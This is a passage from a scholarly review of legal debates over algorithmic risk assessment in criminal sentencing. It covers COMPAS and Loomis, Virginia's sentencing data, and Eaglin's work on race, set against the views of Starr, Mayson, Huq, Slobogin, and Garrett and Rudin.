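These warnings are fair, but a judge who reads them does not learn how much to discount a high score. Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but objected that the court had trouble understanding COMPAS and had refused to let Northpointe file a brief. She would have required trial judges to set out the tool's strengths, weaknesses and relevance in each case. In 2017 the US Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's appeal.

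Indiana's highest court had ruled on risk scores six years before Wisconsin's. A trial judge cited Anthony Malenchik's LSI-R score and a substance abuse screening when sentencing him to six years, two of them suspended, for receiving stolen goods and being a habitual offender. The justices let judges use scores to tailor a penalty but not as aggravating or mitigating factors in setting its length, according to The Indiana Lawyer's *Justices say sentencing scores can be used*. In a companion case, reported by the Indiana Office of Court Services (2010), they found that a judge had not erred in disregarding a score entirely.

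Eaglin reads *Malenchik* as a ruling centered on technical accuracy. But its ban on treating a score as a reason for more punishment would apply however accurate the scores became. Courts still use the Indiana decisions, and vLex's entry for *J.S. v. State* lists an April 2023 appeal among the cases citing them.

### What disclosure would have given Loomis

Rebecca Wexler, a law professor, argued in *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* (2018) that companies should have no special privilege to withhold trade secrets from defendants in criminal cases. A judge can protect a company's business by ordering the defense not to share what it learns. On this view, Loomis was treated unjustly because Northpointe's commercial interest outweighed his interest in testing the evidence.

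Disclosure of the weights would have helped Loomis. His lawyer could have checked the arithmetic, found out whether correcting one answer would have moved him out of the high band, and seen how many points he received for being a man. The last figure is relevant to an objection about values. The court faulted Loomis for not showing that the sentencing judge had relied on gender, but without the weights he could not even show how much gender affected his score.

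Disclosing the formula would not have explained the developers' choices, as Eaglin had noted in 2017, or settled whether the state may punish the defendant more because men like him are often rearrested. It also would not have replaced a validation study in Wisconsin, although an expert could have used the formula to run one. In 2019, Eaglin cited Wexler as support and noted the irony that advocates praise the tools as transparent while many developers refuse to explain them. Their positions are compatible, since Wexler would give defendants the means to contest their scores and Eaglin wants the public to ask whether defendants should be scored.

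### Rights for defendants, few rules for the tools

In 2019 Eaglin mostly saw courts repeating the narrative. *Population-Based Sentencing* (Eaglin 2021) focuses more on how they resist it. The title refers to a long effort by academics and policymakers to have judges sentence according to statistics about crimes and offenders in general, first through guidelines and then through risk tools. According to Eaglin, courts have responded by extending individual procedural rights into sentencing, where those rights once did not apply, and by making procedural rules that leave judges room to pass moral judgment on the person in front of them.

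Both responses appear in *United States v. Booker* (2005). The US Supreme Court applied the right to a jury to facts that raised a sentence under the mandatory federal guidelines, then made the guidelines advisory, which let judges depart from them. It did not rewrite the guidelines or decide whether their numbers were sensible. In *Loomis*, Wisconsin's justices similarly considered what the defendant was entitled to know and required the judge to give his own reasons. They did not say which event a tool should predict, which factors it may count or where its cut-offs should be.

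Advocates of the tools want courts to manage them, and Eaglin agrees that refusing to do so can undermine how the criminal system runs. If appeal courts let vendors decide how a tool is designed and let each trial judge decide how much weight to give its scores, a poor tool can stay in use for years, and two judges can treat the same score in opposite ways. Nevertheless, judges who insist on moral judgment are keeping open a question that a risk score cannot settle, and Eaglin sees an opportunity for opponents of the tools to work with them to make room for deeper changes to the criminal system. The argument is weakest on how a refusal to regulate would lead to those changes, because appeal courts decide individual cases and do not fund alternatives to prison.

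### Virginia's test of the promise

The practical argument for the tools is that better prediction will let judges imprison fewer people. Virginia is a good place to test this claim because the American Law Institute cited the state's nonviolent risk assessment, a tool for drug and property offenders, as a model. Judges are free to ignore the tool's recommendations.

Garrett and Monahan (2020), in *Judging Risk*, analyzed the state's sentencing data for 2016 and surveyed its judges. Of the offenders eligible for the assessment, 46% scored low, but only 42% of these low scorers received an alternative sentence. This rate varied widely between judges and judicial circuits.

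Most judges in the survey accepted that risk should be considered in sentencing, but most also said they lacked adequate alternatives to imprisonment. Alternative sentences were more common where treatment was more available. One judge said they paid little attention to the worksheets and added, "I also don't go to psychics."

These figures describe what judges did with the scores but don't measure the scores' effect, because some of the 19 would have avoided prison anyway. The economists Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac came closer to measuring that effect in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2019). They compared defendants just on either side of a cut-off point, who differ little apart from the label, and looked at how sentences changed after Virginia adopted the tools. Eaglin reports from their draft that defendants who missed the low-risk label received sentences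 29–46% longer, but overall incarceration did not fall.

Both findings can be true at once. Suppose 100 defendants would each serve 12 months without a tool, for a total of 1,200 months. If the tool leads judges to give 10 months to the 50 people it labels low risk and 14 months to the other 50, the second group serves 40% more than the first, but the total stays the same.

This supports Eaglin's prediction that more emphasis on risk would not empty the prisons. The evidence comes from one state, where judges were free to ignore the score and often had nowhere else to send people, so better treatment services might have produced a different result. The National Center for State Courts has cited studies in California and the Netherlands that linked the tools to less incarceration.

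The Virginia research also bears on Eaglin's claim about language, although the researchers did not design it to test that claim. Stevenson and Doleac found that judges were systematically lenient to young defendants, whom the tool rates as high risk because of their age. Courts have long treated youth as a reason for less blame, and Virginia's judges continued to do so despite the high risk scores. At least among these judges, prediction had not displaced older ideas of what a person deserves. Sentencing records cannot show whether the same is true of legislators and voters, who decide how much a state spends on prisons and on other things.

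## 2023 to 2026: race, reform and the positions of other legal scholars

In 2019 Eaglin urged lawmakers to resist risk assessment tools. In *Racializing Algorithms*, Eaglin (2023) argued that resistance is not enough, because a state can repair or abolish its tools and still keep the ideas about race that made the tools attractive.

The argument draws on critical race theory, a movement in legal scholarship that studies how law and racism work together. Its members treat race as a social construct, meaning that people decide which physical features and ancestries matter and what they signify, and that these decisions change over time. Eaglin illustrates this with forced sterilization in the United States, which continued while the racial idea behind it changed. In the 1930s its defenders spoke of purifying the white race. From the 1960s on, they justified sterilizing women who were not white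 by citing the women's supposed social failings.

In *When Critical Race Theory Enters the Law & Technology Frame*, Eaglin (2021) criticized legal scholars for asking how to design or regulate a technology while overlooking how law created the conditions in which people want it. The 2023 article extends this criticism to opponents of risk assessment tools. Scholars who think the country has too many prisoners tend to favor better tools, while those who see a system of control over Black communities tend to oppose the tools altogether. In Eaglin's view, both groups ask how the tools affect racial disparities, and both treat race as a plain social fact that exists independently of law.

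### May a tool use race?

The clearest example in the article is a dispute over whether the tools should use race. None of the tools in use in 2023 counted race as a factor, and some scholars think the Constitution requires leaving it out. Others reply that leaving it out does little, because other factors carry the same information. Crystal Yang and Will Dobbie, whose work Eaglin discusses, found that every commonly used factor correlated with race in pretrial data from New York City. They proposed using race to estimate the model but not to score defendants.

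Eaglin argues that both sides treat race as fixed. The first side says that it is odious to punish people for something they cannot change, which presents race as a permanent fact about a person. The second side needs a race label for everyone in the data, which presents race as something that officials or coders can simply observe. If race looks fixed, racial inequality starts to look natural and efforts to change it look futile.

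The last step is the weakest. Researchers can record race because other people act on it, without believing that it is natural. Eaglin relies on such records too, for example when the 2021 essay reports that 60% of people behind bars are Black or Brown. Nobody could calculate that figure, or ProPublica's error rates, without racial labels. Another weakness is that Eaglin's evidence about who assigns the labels comes from studies of image databases rather than criminal records. The article takes no position on whether a tool should use race, so it can make both sides more careful but cannot settle their dispute.

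Eaglin's *On "Color-blind" and the Algorithm* (2024) returns to the vocabulary of this dispute through an imagined conversation with an alien named AJ, who asks what "color-blind" means. The term cannot mean that algorithms are unable to detect race, because they can infer it from other data. The comparison with blindness also fails, because blind people know race too. Eaglin tells AJ that the term has no settled meaning for algorithms. A legislator who demands a color-blind tool might therefore want one that does not use race as a factor, or one whose results do not differ by race. A tool can easily meet the first demand without meeting the second.

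### Would judges do worse without a tool?

Eaglin also criticizes the assumption that racial prejudice is too deep for people to overcome, so that only a machine can help. The main example is *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019) by the law professor Sandra Mayson. As Eaglin quotes her, Mayson locates the problem in "the nature of prediction itself", because in an unequal society any forecast of crime or arrest carries past inequality forward, and changing the algorithm or its data will not prevent this.

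Mayson nevertheless wanted to keep the tools, because the usual alternative is a judge's own guess, which she expected to produce larger racial disparities. One study she cited, by Marit Rehavi and Sonja Starr, found that Black federal defendants were 1.75 times as likely as similar white defendants to face a charge with a mandatory minimum sentence.

Eaglin gives three answers:

- The studies do not prove that individual prejudice causes the disparities.
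- If race is a product of social circumstances, it makes no sense to imagine two defendants who are identical except for race.
- A choice between a tool and an unaided judge leaves out other reforms, such as community bail funds or more money for institutions that provide care.

The first answer relies too heavily on Rehavi and Starr. Eaglin says they doubted that their results proved massive implicit bias. But in the passage Eaglin quotes, they say implicit bias might well be part of the explanation. They mainly doubt a different explanation, that officials use race to guess who will reoffend.

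The second answer gives a reason to expect less from the tools, because disparities that come from schools, jobs and policing are also in the tools' data. It does not show that judges would do better alone. The third is a good answer for a legislature, which can pay for alternatives, but a judge with a defendant in court tomorrow cannot fund them. Eaglin sets aside Mayson's point about transparency and accountability as outside the article's scope. That point deserved a reply, because outsiders can test a tool's scores against later arrests, as ProPublica did, but can rarely test a judge's private guess that way.

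A better reply to Mayson comes from Starr, a law professor who had written about sentencing tools five years earlier. *Evidence-Based Sentencing and the Scientific Rationalization of Discrimination* (Starr 2014) reported a randomized experiment with fictional cases. The results suggested that a tool replaces a rough guess with a better one and also makes people give risk more weight relative to other considerations.

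A more accurate prediction can lead to a longer sentence. In an invented example, a judge thinks a defendant has a 50% risk of reoffending, when the true risk is 30%, and adds one month to the sentence for every ten points of risk, or five months in all. A tool then gives the correct figure of 30%. If the judge trusts the tool and now adds two months for every ten points, the defendant serves six extra months instead of five.

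Fictional cases are limited evidence about real courts, and Virginia's judges stayed lenient toward young defendants despite their high risk scores. Still, comparing the judge's accuracy with the tool's would not show this effect.

### Why the tools look cheap

The American Law Institute and others recommend risk assessment partly because it saves money. Eaglin replies that taxpayers had already paid for much of it. From 1968 to 1982, the federal Law Enforcement Assistance Administration gave grants for crime control. Its annual budget rose from about $60 million to a peak of more than $1 billion. Most of the money went to policing, but some supported sentencing guidelines and shared databases of criminal records. In 1995, Congress began paying states to automate those records.

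This history extends the 2017 account of how developers work. The arrest records that Ohio's team used were easy to obtain because governments had spent decades collecting them. No government made a similar effort to record, for example, which defendants lost a home or a job after being wrongly labeled high-risk.

Eaglin argues that people neglect these costs because of a racial assumption. They believe that technology fights prejudice, so spending on it seems morally right and beyond question. A simpler explanation is that the money was spent long ago and mostly for other purposes, so an agency choosing a tool today never sees the cost. The article doesn't offer evidence that would distinguish between these explanations.

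### Ferguson and the prominence of the debate

Courts used statistical prediction for decades with little public argument. In *Opening the Black Box* (2025), Eaglin tried to explain why that changed after 2014. On August 9, 2014, a police officer in Ferguson, Missouri, shot and killed Michael Brown, a young Black man, and protests spread across the country.

The title plays on three meanings of "black box". The first is a device. Pictures of police with armored vehicles and tear gas made people doubt that new technology always improves criminal justice. The second is a system with racial effects, which had mainly concerned racial justice advocates but became a mainstream subject. The third is a cell. US Justice Department investigators found that Ferguson's court used the threat of jail to collect fines, and that Black people made up 96% of those known to have been arrested solely because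 of an outstanding municipal warrant.

Eaglin says that the protests opened doors for the debate about algorithms, but she expressly does not claim that they caused it. Her caution is wise, because the criticism began before the protests. Eric Holder criticized sentencing algorithms on August 1, eight days before Brown's death, and Starr's newspaper article against them appeared the day after it. The Ferguson protests may still help explain why the criticism lasted.

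Eaglin finds other explanations incomplete. Critics had also attacked algorithms for credit scoring and hiring on racial grounds, yet these drew less attention. But that difference could have arisen without Ferguson, because a longer prison sentence is more alarming than a refused loan. The essay's most direct evidence comes from Anita Allen and Christopher Muhawe, who write about privacy as a civil right. They noted that the Black Lives Matter movement spurred people working on data protection to make technological harms part of the next big conversation about racial injustice.

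The essay strengthens one claim from 2019, that Holder's speech met with hostility. Eaglin now cites Richard Kopf, a federal judge who called Holder's concern an "implicit call to reject science".

Eaglin also warns that the debate is stagnating. Some scholars want to fix the technology, some the law, and some both. They usually study one technology at a time, while activists who protested after Ferguson saw tasers, algorithms and electronic monitors as parts of the same problem. Eaglin wants legal scholars to consider these technologies together.

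A hypothetical case shows what they might find. Software sends police to a neighborhood, where they arrest a man for a minor offense. The arrest raises his risk score, so a judge orders him to wear an ankle monitor. The monitor reports that he came home late, and the violation goes into his record. A study of the risk tool alone would start from the recorded arrest and might find that the tool predicts well. Eaglin does not propose a rule for governing such a chain of events.

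### Five other positions

The 2025 essay places Starr among those who would fix the technology, Aziz Huq among those who would fix the law, and Mayson among those who would fix both. All three have more in common with Eaglin than these labels suggest.

Starr argued that basing sentences on demographic and socioeconomic factors is unconstitutional as well as bad policy. The Equal Protection Clause requires a state to justify treating people differently by sex, for example, and Starr found the tools too weak to justify doing so. Eric Loomis brought his objection about gender as a due process claim, so the Wisconsin court did not settle the equal protection question.

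Starr also noticed, three years before Eaglin made a similar point, that the tools do not estimate how a particular sentence would change a defendant's risk. The two scholars differ on which problems would remain after a reform. A tool without sex, education or income could still count arrests from heavily policed neighborhoods, which was one of Eaglin's main objections in 2017. Starr's constitutional argument also depends partly on how poorly the tools predict, so a tool that predicted much better would weaken it but would not affect Eaglin's argument.

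Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, argued in *Racial Equity in Algorithmic Criminal Justice* (2019) that equality law fits algorithms badly. Courts look for officials who act on racial hostility or stereotypes, and for rules that openly classify people by race. But software that combines many sources of data has no motives, and removing race from its factors may not change the results. Huq also criticized Starr for condemning a whole class of tools as overtly discriminatory.

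Huq would judge a tool by whether it deepens racial stratification, meaning the lasting ranking of racial groups in society. Detention can also hurt a prisoner's children and neighbors, and Huq argues that for minor crimes these wider harms fall mostly on minority communities. For those crimes, he would set a different cutoff for each racial group.

Suppose a minor offense does 10 units of harm, and detaining someone to prevent it does 4 units of harm to that person. Detention is then worthwhile if the risk of the offense is above 40%. If detention also does 2 units of harm to family and neighbors, the cut-off rises to 60%. For a serious crime that does 100 units of harm, where a longer confinement does 40 units of harm to the person detained, the same 2 units raise the cut-off only from 40% to 42%. Huq therefore accepts a single cut-off for serious crimes. That conclusion depends on the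 harm to others staying small, but a long prison term may do far more damage to a prisoner's children than a short one.

Huq admits that governments have not collected the data this method needs, and that courts might strike down separate cut-offs. Eaglin worries instead that any such system gives officials or companies the power to decide who belongs to which race. But Huq is a poor example of a scholar who treats race as a plain fact. He wrote that criminal justice "can be both racist and race making", which is close to Eaglin's thesis four years later. He also examined policing, bail and sentencing tools in one framework, so Eaglin's call to think across technologies had at least a partial precedent.

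Christopher Slobogin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, is much more hopeful. *Just Algorithms* (2021), as Eaglin quotes it, argues that well-designed tools can reduce detention and shorten prison sentences without much added danger to the public. He would require officials to follow the results of well-validated tools, which would restrain the "human urge to incapacitate".

The Virginia results do not refute this proposal, because judges there were free to ignore the scores. But a binding score would conflict with the limits that the Wisconsin Supreme Court set in *Loomis*. Slobogin and Eaglin both want fewer people in prison, but they disagree about what should replace it. Eaglin fears that risk assessment tools will move people from prison to intensive supervision and leave the wider system in place.

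Brandon Garrett, a law professor, and Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, defended a right to interpretable tools in *The Right to a Glass Box* (2024). They object to artificial intelligence that even experts cannot fully understand, arguing that it endangers public safety and constitutional rights. Eaglin replies that people's assumptions about society may also be hidden. Openness about both the tools and the assumptions matters, but the right would help most against complex software. Most tools in criminal law in 2023 did not use machine learning, and many just add up points, so a defendant could follow the calculation if the developer published it.

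| | Main problem | Remedy | Role of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eaglin (2023) | Ideas about race that make the tools seem necessary | Legal scholarship that exposes those ideas, whether it favors regulation or abolition | Cannot justify a tool by itself |
| Starr | Factors such as sex and poverty | Remove them from the tools | Weak predictions help make these factors unconstitutional |
| Mayson | Prediction carries inequality forward | Keep the tools, but treat risk as a reason for support | Cannot remove the disparity |
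| Huq | Coercion that costs a minority group more than it gains | Set cut-offs by the effect on racial stratification | Useful only alongside a count of the costs |
| Slobogin | Too much detention, based on intuition | Make officials follow validated tools | Essential |
| Garrett and Rudin | Tools that nobody can fully understand | A right to interpretable tools | Not enough without interpretability |

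### Fairness measures and the lack of legal rules

Huq's article is also a good reply to Eaglin's claim that arguments about accuracy crowd out arguments about values. Huq reduced the many technical definitions of fairness to four, showed which ones conflict, and argued that nobody can choose between them without saying why racial equality matters in criminal law. His work on fairness measures led directly to the question Eaglin wants people to discuss.

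Eaglin answered in 2023 that such debates make race seem fixed, but that is a different problem. Eaglin's own proposals also need these measures. In 2017 Eaglin suggested that officials might publish how risk labels differ by race. Eaglin wrote in 2023 that she would still make many of the 2017 proposals, but would add a conclusion about the racial assumptions that stand in their way.

Eaglin's history of the debate raises a similar difficulty. In 2019 Eaglin used the COMPAS dispute and *Loomis* as examples of how the promise of accuracy narrows discussion. According to the 2025 essay, both entered public debate about race and criminal law between 2016 and 2020, and both still influence policy. ProPublica's error rates evidently brought race to a large audience. Eaglin does not address the tension, but the warning about stagnation suggests that both claims could be true if an argument about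 error rates starts a debate and later confines it. To support that explanation, Eaglin would need to show which questions scholars or lawmakers dropped once they began to argue about error rates.

The later articles also offer few rules that a court or legislature could apply. Eaglin concedes that this may not satisfy readers who want a legal fix, but argues that such a fix would leave the underlying assumptions unchanged. Eaglin instead says that scholars who favor abolition should explain how racial assumptions keep people from accepting the alternatives, and that those who favor regulation should explain how racism blocks better rules. Eaglin also warns that readers may dismiss abolition as utopian and that proposals for regulation may make the tools look more legitimate.

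This division of labor is reasonable, because not every legal scholar has to draft statutes. But Eaglin gives no way to tell whether the new kind of scholarship is working. A state can check whether it has removed a factor from a tool or reduced its prison population, but it is much harder to check whether a law review article has weakened an assumption about race, or whether that would change anyone's sentence.

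Starr's narrower objection influenced Pennsylvania's sentencing commission, which cited Starr's work in 2015 as a reason to study the effect of removing demographic factors from its draft tool. The commission later dropped one of those factors, the defendant's county.
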